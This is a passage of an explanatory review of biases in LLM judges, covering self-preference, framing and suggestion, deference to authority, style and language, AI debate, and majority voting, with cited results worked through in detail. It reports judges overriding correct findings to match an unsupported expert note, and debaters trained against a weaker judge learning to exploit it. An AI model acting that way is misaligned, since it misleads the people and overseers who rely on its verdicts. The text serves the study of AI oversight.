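Yet the experiment doesn't show that a judge favours its own text in particular. When judges compared two models' summaries, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own, by 12 to 15.5 points after controls. When human ratings were used to measure quality, no model had a statistically significant preference for itself over another model, but there were too few ratings to rule out a sizable one. The résumé judges may mostly have favoured machine-written prose, whichever model wrote it. Applicants who write without a chatbot are at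 the same disadvantage either way, but the distinction matters to employers because switching to another company's model might not help.

### Why contested questions are the hardest case

Judges are more likely to be uncertain on contested questions, so guessing can account for more of their apparent self-preference. The stand-in test could remove the guesses, but it needs items where the judge's own answer is worse, and people disagree about which answers are worse.

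Gold judges don't solve this problem. Chen and colleagues compared theirs with human raters on 100 pairs. The stronger model's overall win rates nearly matched, at 66% and 63%, but the gold judges and the humans picked the same winner in only 74 pairs. On a question about values, there may be no better answer to identify.

A judge's preference for its own writing is also hard to separate from its preference for its own opinions. A model that leans toward the view that a higher minimum wage costs jobs will probably argue for that view in its essay, and as a judge it may prefer any essay that does. Such a judge would repeatedly pick its own essay even if it gave no weight to who wrote it.

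An experimenter can separate the two by having the judge and another model each write an essay for both sides. If the essays are equally well written, s is the judge's lean toward "yes" and c is its preference for its own text, then:

log-odds of choosing the "yes" essay = s + c, when the judge wrote "yes" and the other model wrote "no"

log-odds of choosing the "yes" essay = s − c, when the other model wrote "yes" and the judge wrote "no"

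Suppose the judge chooses "yes" 73% of the time in the first arrangement and 62% in the second. The log-odds are about 1.0 and 0.5, so s is 0.75 and c is 0.25. This judge mainly favours the conclusion "yes" and only slightly favours its own writing. Nobody has to know the right answer about the minimum wage to use this test, but the essays must be equally well written, and people on both sides may be able to agree on whether they are.

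### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the writers. This avoids direct self-preference and should avoid most family preference, but it does not prevent preference leakage or a general bias toward machine-written prose. In a dispute between two people, if only one of them used a particular model, the judge should be unrelated to that model too.

When several judges are available, software can pull their ratings toward the consensus. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, found that judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. Their correction narrowed this range to between 15% lower and 4% higher and raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers warn that if most of the judges share a bias, the correction may reinforce it.

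Xu, Li and Jiang report that taking a majority vote between GPT-4o and two small Llama models with little self-preference cut the bias toward GPT-4o's own summaries over human ones from 82% to 30%. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have cut it to 41%, because the tosses would disagree half the time, leaving the decision to GPT-4o, and would otherwise settle the vote at random. Most of the improvement could therefore come from added noise, which would weaken GPT-4o's justified preferences just as much.

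Removing authors' names does no harm and is sensible given the label-swapping experiment and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). But a judge can still respond to a familiar style. Telling the judges not to consider whether a person or an AI had written a résumé reduced the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3.

One way to reduce a judge's bias towards its own writing is to have another model rewrite both answers in the same style. When Chen and colleagues did this, Llama-3.1-8B overrated its own answers by 7.2 points instead of 18.7. They checked that the rewriting barely changed the meaning of the answers. On a contested question, though, even a small change can matter, since turning "may reduce employment" into "reduces employment" changes the claim. The rewriting model also leaves its own style on both texts,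 so it shouldn't be related to the judge.

A more direct approach is to change the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calculated the average difference between a judge's activations in biased and unbiased verdicts, then added that difference to its activations as it judged. They also used an optimization algorithm to search for a suitable adjustment. They tested both methods on one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three of the four versions of these methods reversed 97% of the verdicts in which the judge had chosen its own summary and independent judges had preferred the other.

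The adjustments also reversed many correct verdicts. With authors' names hidden, the averaging method reversed 87% of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly chosen its own summary. If a judge chose its own summary 100 times and was right 60 times, averaging would correct about 39 of the 40 errors but turn 52 correct verdicts into errors. The optimized version would create fewer new errors, about 28, but it also reversed half of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly chosen the other summary.

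Ordinary fine-tuning reversed only 49% of the unjustified choices, but only 11% of the justified ones. In the same example, it would correct about 20 errors and create 7, which is better than the averaging method. Both methods need access to the model's weights or a developer's training service. The study selected its "unjustified" cases without the stand-in baseline that several of its researchers introduced later, so some of the verdicts it corrected may have been guesses rather than favoritism.

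## How far do wording, suggestion and style move a verdict?

A judge's verdict on two minimum-wage essays can change even if their order and authorship stay the same. It may change if the user rewords the question, tells the judge that most readers preferred one essay, or mentions that a professor recommended it. It may also change if someone lengthens, polishes or translates an essay without adding an argument. Framing sensitivity means that a verdict changes because of wording or context that doesn't affect the merits.

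Some changes of verdict are justified. "Did the increase lead to job losses?" and "Did total employment fall?" can have different correct answers, as explained earlier, even though they look like two wordings of one question. A professor's recommendation can also be evidence, if the professor has read studies that the judge hasn't. So an experiment reveals an error only if what it changed had no bearing on the merits, or deserved less weight than the judge gave it.

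### The wording of the question

These two questions mean the same thing:

- Was employment lower with the increase than it would have been without it?
- Would employment have been higher without the increase than it was with it?

Words such as "lower" or "higher" can pull a model's answer toward them even when the question doesn't sound slanted. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested this in *More or Less Wrong* with 300 arithmetic problems that compared two people, for example by the time they spent on home maintenance. The correct answer was always "more", "less" or "equal". Adding one of these words to the prompt shifted the errors toward it. With neutral wording, the six models rarely answered "equal" by mistake, but when the prompt hinted at equality, the rate of this mistake reached 94% in the worst case. The larger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally made fewer such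 errors. Reasoning in free text before answering reduced the errors more reliably than reasoning in a fixed data format.

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, kept the evidence fixed while the question named either the correct answer or a wrong one. In one case, a person wants to file a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct legal category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". The model might read "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?" after the same story. The researchers wrote 54,756 questions about 756 situations in law, medicine, finance and robotics, and tested nine open models on all but the robotics tasks. These are some of the multiple-choice results:

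| Model | Accuracy when the question names the correct answer | Accuracy when it names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% |

With a neutral question, accuracy was between 55% and 62%. The small models mostly accepted whatever the question suggested, while the largest model was far less affected.

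On yes/no questions, the models also tended to say yes. In the published example, the model agreed that the small claim was a courts question and then agreed that it was not one. No model answered every yes/no version correctly for any situation. That standard is demanding because each situation had about 63 versions. A model that was right 98% of the time, with unrelated errors, would meet it for only 28% of situations. These models averaged 52% to 61% accuracy, far below that level.

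Kim and colleagues report that a misleading reason did little harm unless the question also named a wrong answer. Their example doesn't support this well, because the question with the misleading reason names the correct category. The models also had to answer immediately, in a few words, and they answered questions rather than judging other people's answers. The results are therefore better evidence about small, cheap judges than about current judges that reason before answering.

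### A catalogue of biases

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, compiled twelve biases of LLM judges and a procedure, called CALM, for measuring them. For most of the biases, the judge compares two answers, and then compares them again after an edit that shouldn't affect the outcome. Another model makes the edit, or the researchers insert a remark into the instructions. The catalogue can be grouped by what changes:

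| What changes | Bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge hears about an answer | Bandwagon | 90% of people believe that this answer is better |
| | Refinement awareness | The answer is a revised version of an earlier one |
| | Distraction | The answer's author loves pasta |
| The apparent source | Authority | A made-up book citation follows the answer |
| | Compassion fade | The judge sees the names of the models that wrote the answers |
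| | Diversity | The judge learns the author's sex, race, sexuality or HIV status |
| Style | Verbosity | The answer is longer but contains nothing new |
| | Sentiment | The answer has a cheerful or frustrated tone |
| The judging itself | Position | The answers swap places |
| | Self-enhancement | The judge wrote one of the answers |
| | Fallacy oversight | The reasoning contains a logical error |
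| | Chain of thought | The judge solves the problem before comparing |

Ye and colleagues' main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. The baseline for it is the consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge repeats the comparison without the edit. If 90% of verdicts stay the same after the edit and 92% after repetition, the edit accounts for only about two percentage points of the changes. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

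Some entries in the catalogue aren't always faults. A judge that solves the problem first should sometimes reach a different verdict, because it has learned something. A citation can also deserve credit if the judge can check it. The made-up book in the test deserved none, but a judge without access to a library or the web can't tell it from a real one.

### What happens when an expert has already "decided"?

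If judges defer to authority because they can't check the facts, giving them tools should help. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this on judges deciding whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software) had completed a task, such as moving customer records into a database. The judges could inspect the result with tools suited to the task, such as database queries or web searches. Checks supplied with each of the five datasets determined the correct verdict.

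Each judge assessed every case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the case three more times, with a note contradicting that verdict. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently concluded, depending on the first verdict, either that it met all the requirements or that it left some unmet. The note contained no evidence.

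| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 65% | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 33% | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 46% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 42% | 70.5% | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the notes and the least accurate with them. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the notes best, but it had produced the agents' work in two of the datasets, so some of that resistance may be a preference for its own work. On the other three datasets, the notes overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts and 40% of Opus's.

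In one case, an agent had to identify instruments in a museum's collection and called one a huqin, while the museum's label was "erhu". Sonnet 4.6, acting as the judge, usually accepted the answer after looking up the words and finding that the erhu belongs to the huqin family. When it was also given a note reporting failure, it found the same fact but rejected the answer, applying a stricter criterion to the same evidence. A judge could very easily do the same on a contested question.

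Brown and colleagues used three models, including Opus 4.7 itself, to classify the harmful changes. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then overrode it to match the note. The two open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. Across all judges, invented evidence was most common on questions of plain success or failure, where it accounted for 33% of the harmful changes. On open-ended qualities such as robustness, where a judge can reinterpret what it already knows, judges invented evidence less often and deferred to the note more often. The percentages are approximate because language models made the classifications.

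The Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often when they took more steps to investigate a case. This correlation doesn't show that investigating made them more suggestible, because harder cases probably require more steps and also leave more room for doubt.

### Which suggestions work best?

To find out why the note had an effect, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts and had it mark which of seven or nine kinds of fault it found, with and without a note about them. The effect is the share of previously unmarked faults that Sonnet marked after reading the note. If it marked two of seven faults without the note and four with it, the effect is two out of five, or 40%.

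| Feature | Version of the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the faults are present | 65% |
| | States that a review flagged them and asks the judge to check | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Unspecified reviewer | 69% |
| | No source for the finding | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Another LLM judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
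| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

Stating a conclusion moved the judge about three times as much as asking it to check for one. Attributing the conclusion to a named expert had the largest effect, but removing the source only reduced it from 80% to 62%. A note that named a source without stating a conclusion had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length. Most of the effect therefore came from the claim itself, and the source added to it. These results come from one judge. They measure how much its verdicts moved, but not whether they became less accurate, because nobody had established which faults were present.

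False reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success on four of the five datasets. On web research, for example, false reports of failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts, compared with 14% for false reports of success. The exception was a set of software repairs, where the figures were 21% and 36%. The usual pattern may arise because a judge can justify agreeing with a report of failure by reading just one requirement more strictly.

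Even when the note's writer admitted to having only skimmed the work and said it "might not" be complete, an average of 11% of correct verdicts changed, compared with 31% for the confident expert. A user who adds "I suspect essay B is weaker, but see what you think" may therefore get a less independent verdict than they asked for.

### When should a judge defer?

The notes in this experiment always contradicted the judge, so about three-quarters of them were wrong. The judge didn't know that, and an expert's opinion would normally be worth something. Suppose the expert is right with probability r, whichever verdict is correct, and makes errors unrelated to the judge's. If the expert disagrees with the judge, then:

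odds that the judge's verdict is right = odds before the note × (1 − r) / r

Suppose a judge is 90% confident in its verdict, which means odds of 9 to 1. If an expert who is right 80% of the time disagrees, the odds fall to 9 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of being right, so the judge should keep its verdict but report less confidence. If the expert is right 95% of the time, the judge's chance of being right falls to 32%, and it should change its verdict.

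We can apply this to one of Brown and colleagues' cases, in which an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge found all 200 records and was 99% confident that the agent had succeeded. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 records but deferred to the expert, and was 70% confident that the agent had failed. That change would be reasonable only if the expert were right about 99.6% of the time. The judge had no evidence that the expert was that reliable, and the note contained no reason to doubt the records. The judge was therefore wrong to change its verdict, although it could fairly have lowered its confidence a little.

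What counts as fair depends on the kind of dispute. A survey of labor economists is evidence about whether the minimum wage reduced employment, though the underlying studies are better evidence. If two parties have agreed that an expert will define a disputed term, the judge should defer completely to that definition. On a question of values, the fact that 90% of people favor one answer matters only if the user wants to know what people favor.

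### Do pleas change verdicts?

The people in a dispute also try to influence the judge directly. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different political views in 500 invented criminal cases. Each model decided the cases with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant offered excuses, expressed remorse or appealed for sympathy. For most models, about 70% to 80% of decisions stayed the same, and the range across all 20 was 68% to 86%.

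When the statement changed decisions, it often made them harsher, and the average verdict became harsher for 15 of the 20 models. Gemini 3 Flash reduced the charge in 15% of cases and increased it in 5%, while Qwen3 reduced it in 11% and increased it in 19%. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

Wu compares this inertia with research in which most human jurors keep their first impression. The comparison is loose because the models apparently made the two decisions in separate calls, so the first couldn't influence the second. An unchanged verdict is also correct if the statement adds emotion but no relevant facts. Some of the changes may be noise, since the main analysis doesn't subtract how often a verdict changes when the same prompt is repeated.

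The match between a defendant's background and a juror's politics predicted the statement's effect better than the statement's emotional force or remorse did. The researcher assigned those politics, so the result shows how models portray partisan jurors, but not how they would judge without a role.

### Length and style

Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) separated length from content in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* by building answers from a fixed number of true and false statements. They left some answers brief and added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to others. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborated one. It also always preferred an answer with headings or similar formatting. But it marked answers down for obvious filler, so it was responding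 to the appearance of substance rather than to length alone.

Among 15 judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, this bias was strong in cheap models and absent in the strongest ones. When Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker judges, compared 30 answers in pairs, the five with the most wins included, on average, only half of the five completely correct answers. A statistical correction for elaboration, which a later section explains, raised that share to 82%.

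The result for strong judges may not carry over to contested questions. The answers in Xu and colleagues' study contained plain factual errors, and a judge that spots them has little need to rely on style. In the model used for position bias, an elaborate style helps an answer most when the judge sees little difference in quality. Even the best judge may see little difference between two competent essays on the minimum wage. A user can check for this effect by preparing a brief and an elaborate version of each essay, with the same arguments, and seeing whether the winner depends on which versions are compared.

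### Language

An answer's language is harder to treat as style alone, because a judge may understand one answer better than another. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. When both answers were in the same language, accuracy was highest for European languages, lower for Asian ones and lowest for Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than guessing.

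The researchers also paired an English answer with one in another language. If a judge is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% when the other one is, it favors English by 20 points. When the question was in English, most judges favored the English answer. The language of the answers usually mattered more than the language of the question. One exception was a judge trained for multilingual evaluation, which almost always favored the non-English answer when the question was in that answer's language.

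Zhou and colleagues found that the preference for English remained when answers were equally predictable to the judge, and that predictability and preference had only a weak to moderate correlation. Predictability, one of the proposed causes of self-preference, therefore does not seem to fully explain the preference for English. In an international dispute, translating both statements into one language would remove the direct advantage of writing in English, but it wouldn't help if the judge understands that language poorly or the translation loses a qualification.

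### Rewording the question and hiding the source

Asking a yes/no question both ways can cancel a tendency to say yes. Let q be the judge's belief in a claim, measured in log-odds, and a its tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. Then:

log-odds of "yes" to the claim = q + a

log-odds of "yes" to its negation = −q + a

Subtracting the second question's log-odds from the first's and halving the result gives q, the corrected log-odds of "yes". Suppose a judge says yes 73% of the time to "Did the increase reduce total employment?" and 50% of the time to "Did the increase fail to reduce total employment?" The log-odds are 1 and 0, so q is 0.5, and the corrected chance of "yes" is 62%. The correction assumes that the judge is equally inclined to agree with both wordings, and it can't remove a slant that both share, such as calling the increase "reckless".

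A model can also consider another wording itself. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) studied stereotypes phrased in two ways, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". Their method has the model consider the alternative wording, write guidelines for a fair answer, and revise its first answer. In tests of eight small open models on one benchmark, this reduced the difference in bias between wordings by 92%. But the questions didn't give enough information to decide, so the correct answer was always "unknown", and a model that became more cautious about everything would improve just as much. On contested questions, the same method might produce ties where the evidence supports an answer.

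Brown and colleagues' best remedy for suggestions was one line telling the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. With Sonnet 4.6, the line reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. (The 18% may be higher than Sonnet's earlier 11% because of how the datasets were weighted. Giving all five equal weight would raise the 11% to about 17%.) At these rates, the line improves accuracy as long as fewer than about 42% of the notes that contradict the judge are right, so a user with a very reliable reviewer would get better accuracy without it. The researchers also wrote the line knowing what kind of note the judge would receive, so it may work less well against other suggestions.

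Hiding a reviewer's name but not the conclusion would probably achieve little, because Sonnet responded strongly to claims without a source. Hiding the whole review removes the suggestion, but also any evidence in it. Names can also be relevant. In the test of responses about international conflicts, a judge might need to know the country to recognize loaded language.

A user can avoid most of this loss by asking for a verdict without the review or the source, then asking again in a separate call that includes it. If the verdict changes, the user can check whether the new explanation cites a fact that the judge had missed. In another of Brown and colleagues' cases, a false claim about a director's favorite films had passed because the web page listing them was blocked. After reading a note that reported failure, the judge found an archived copy of the page that showed the claim was false.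 Anyone could check that evidence, whereas the judge that rejected the 200 migrated records relied only on the expert's word.

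## Do debates and panels of judges reduce errors?

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge reads both arguments before deciding, whereas a reviewer's note argues for only one side. In a debate about a minimum wage increase, one model would argue that the increase reduced total employment and the other that it didn't. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They expected lies to be harder to tell convincingly than to refute, which would give the honest side an advantage.

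Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant defends the correct answer in about half the sessions and a wrong one in the rest.

### Debates about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on 121 factual claims about COVID-19, for example that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms. Each claim was labelled true or false based on scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and it could cite both accurate and misleading web pages, which the judges couldn't open. Each judge gave an answer before and after three rounds of arguments and questions.

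The 68 human judges lived in the United States. Half had mainstream beliefs about the pandemic. The other half were skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The table shows their accuracy in 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
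| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, so strong prior beliefs didn't prevent people from learning from it. Among skeptics, however, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy wasn't statistically significant.

Consultancy did badly because people tended to believe the consultant. Across all judges, 84% gave the right answer after hearing a correct consultant, but only 37% did after hearing a wrong one. A debate always includes the case for the correct answer, while about half of the consultancies leave it out. Consultancy is therefore easy to beat, and the experiment doesn't show whether debate would also beat a neutral summary of the evidence on both sides.

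Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always claims 50% confidence scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates but 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than if they had always claimed 50% confidence.

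The way the researchers chose the judges weakens the comparison. All 68 people judged the consultancies, but the researchers picked only 51 of them to judge the debates, based on their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Those 51 weren't much more accurate than the full group beforehand, but they had now had practice, and careful readers may gain more from a good argument. This casts more doubt on debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy than on the rise from 63.2% to 70.1% within the debates.

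Rahman and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLM judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, about the same as people. GPT-4o did better when prompted to act as one of the human participants, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy was 77.3% when the debaters didn't know about the persona and 78.5% when they did. This is surprising because many of the personas held skeptical beliefs. The study doesn't establish the cause.

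### Newer models and unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror molecules and nuclear fusion. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and gave up. Someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the false one.

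Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Each of the 507 human judges saw only one debate or consultancy. The main result comes from 92 of them, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

With only 92 people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. But another 232 people read a debate and answered again before joining a group discussion. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 48% before the debate to 59% after it, with 58 people correcting a wrong answer and 25 switching from a right answer to a wrong one. That is much stronger evidence that debate helped, although 59% is still a poor result for a question with two options.

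LLM judges started from a very different position, because they already knew most of the answers. The table shows the five larger models, which received no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns follow from the changes of answer that Carro and colleagues report:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.30% | 57.61% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (10.5%) |
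| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6.1%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10.5%) |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not (p = 0.068). Sonnet's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

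The title of the study suggests that people correct their errors and models don't, but three of the five models corrected a larger share of their errors than people did. Whether this raises accuracy depends on the starting point:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × l

Here p is the accuracy before the debate, c is the share of wrong answers corrected and l is the share of right answers changed to wrong ones. People's accuracy rose by 0.587 × 0.352 − 0.413 × 0.105, or about 16 points. With the same c and l, the accuracy of a judge that started at 85% would fall by about 4 points, because it would have more right answers to lose. At these rates, debate helps only judges that start below about 77%. This is only a rough guide, because a strong judge's errors may be harder to correct than a beginner's, but it shows that the contrast between people and models comes partly from what they knew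 beforehand.

Carro and colleagues similarly argue that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They cite earlier experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and debate helped LLM judges. When Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage, debate was little better than asking the judge directly. A user with a capable judge should therefore compare debate with both consultancy and a direct verdict, which takes less compute.

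Three small open models judged less accurately after debates. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a significant decline. Position bias explains much of it. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the correct answer came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Showing each debate in both orders exposes this bias but doesn't make the judge accurate, because a judge that always picks the first argument will be right exactly half the time.

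The researchers also told the models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, so that about half of the judges would start out wrong, as people did. When the assigned belief was false, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates, while Sonnet's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the judge to stay in character but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may simply have been following the instructions.

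### Debates without a known answer

The statements in both studies were either true or false, and Carro and colleagues chose them for that reason. They note that a debate on a subjective question could change people's views without showing that their judgment had improved. We can't count corrected errors when the question is whether higher wages justify some lost jobs. Debate also doesn't make judges neutral, since most of those tested on the No-Consensus Benchmark still chose a winner in the majority of debates.

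Debate can help more with the factual part of such a dispute. If one essay cites a study of restaurant jobs as proof that total employment fell, an opponent can point out that the study covered only restaurants. But in these experiments, one side could always draw on the truth. When the evidence is incomplete, both sides can cite sound studies, and refuting a weak conclusion may take more than exposing a false statement.

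Both studies also had the same model argue each side, which kept the debaters about equally skilled. In a real contract dispute, one party may have a better advocate than the other. Neither study trained its debaters to win. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters against a weaker LLM judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

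### Why voting helps only if errors differ

A panel of judges can outvote a member that makes a mistake, provided the others don't make it too. Suppose each judge is right with probability p and their errors are independent. A majority of three is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 91.4% of the time. This figure is too optimistic for LLM judges, because a misleading claim or a missing document can lead all of them to the same wrong verdict.

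Yang and colleagues model this with a beta-binomial distribution. Each case has its own probability q that a judge will decide it correctly, close to 1 for an easy case and close to 0 for a case that misleads nearly every judge. The judges decide each case independently, but they all share its q. Across cases, q follows a beta distribution:

q ~ Beta(α, β), with α = ps, β = (1 − p)s and s = 1/ρ − 1

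Here p is a single judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. As ρ approaches 0, all cases become equally difficult and the errors become independent. As ρ approaches 1, the judges are either all right or all wrong on each case, so voting gives the same verdict as a single judge.

With p = 0.82 and ρ = 0.6, s is 0.667, α is 0.547 and β is 0.12. On a single case, a majority of three judges is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Under this distribution, q² averages 0.761 and q³ averages 0.727, so the panel's accuracy is 3 × 0.761 − 2 × 0.727 = 0.829, less than one percentage point above a single judge's 0.82.

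The model also gives the chance that a second judge is wrong when the first one is, which equals 1 − p + ρp. The table shows the results for judges with 82% accuracy:

| Error correlation | Second judge wrong if the first is | Majority of three right | Majority of seven right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 91.4% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 43% | 85.6% | 87.5% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 82.0% | 82.1% |

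When the correlation between judges' errors is 0.6, adding four judges raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Correlated errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. When all three judges on a panel agree, their verdict is right 99% of the time if their errors are independent, but 88% of the time if the correlation is 0.6.

An accuracy of 82% and a correlation of 0.6 are realistic inputs. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a slightly higher accuracy, 84–85%, for a single-model system on political and cryptocurrency markets. All the correlations Yang and colleagues report between repeated verdicts from one model on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, are above 0.6. They were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models, even with the temperature raised to 0.7 to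 make the verdicts more varied. Qwen3-1.7B was 46.3% accurate when asked once, 47.5% when asked three times and 48.2% when asked five times.

When Yang and colleagues assumed that judges' errors were independent, their predictions for such panels were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on another dataset. Their beta-binomial predictions were off by only 0.8 and 0.4. But they estimated ρ from the same votes, so this tests how well the model describes those votes, not how well it would forecast new ones. A user would have to estimate ρ on one set of cases and hope that it holds on the next.

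Asking one model the same question repeatedly can also leave errors in place in real disputes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked Qwen Max to settle 259 disputed prediction markets, three times each. It gave the same answer every time in 249 markets, and its answers varied in the other 10. Its majority answer differed from the final ruling in 28 markets, so in at least 18 of those it contradicted the ruling in all three runs.

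### Voting or discussion?

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people by combining the answers of participants who had read the same debate. They formed the 72 groups of three afterwards, so the members never voted together. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before they read the debate and in 62.5% after. Giving more weight to more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

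Most of that improvement comes from the debate rather than voting. Individuals in the larger pool of 324 people were right 59% of the time after a debate, so voting seems to have added about 4 points and weighting by confidence another 3. If three judges were each right 59% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right about 63% of the time. That matches the result for unweighted voting, but 72 groups are too few to show that people's errors were independent.

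Weighting by confidence makes sense for people because confident participants were right more often. When groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after a debate, their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The LLM panels had three or seven members. The researchers gave a bare majority a true belief in half of the panels and a false one in the rest. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a simple vote was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, which isn't a significant change. Panels of seven copies reached 56.3%, which isn't significantly better than three. The design keeps these figures near 50%, because if judges mostly keep their assigned beliefs, half of the panels will vote for the wrong answer, whatever their size. The experiment shows that a simple vote can't remove an error that most members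 share, but it doesn't measure how often most members of a real panel share one.

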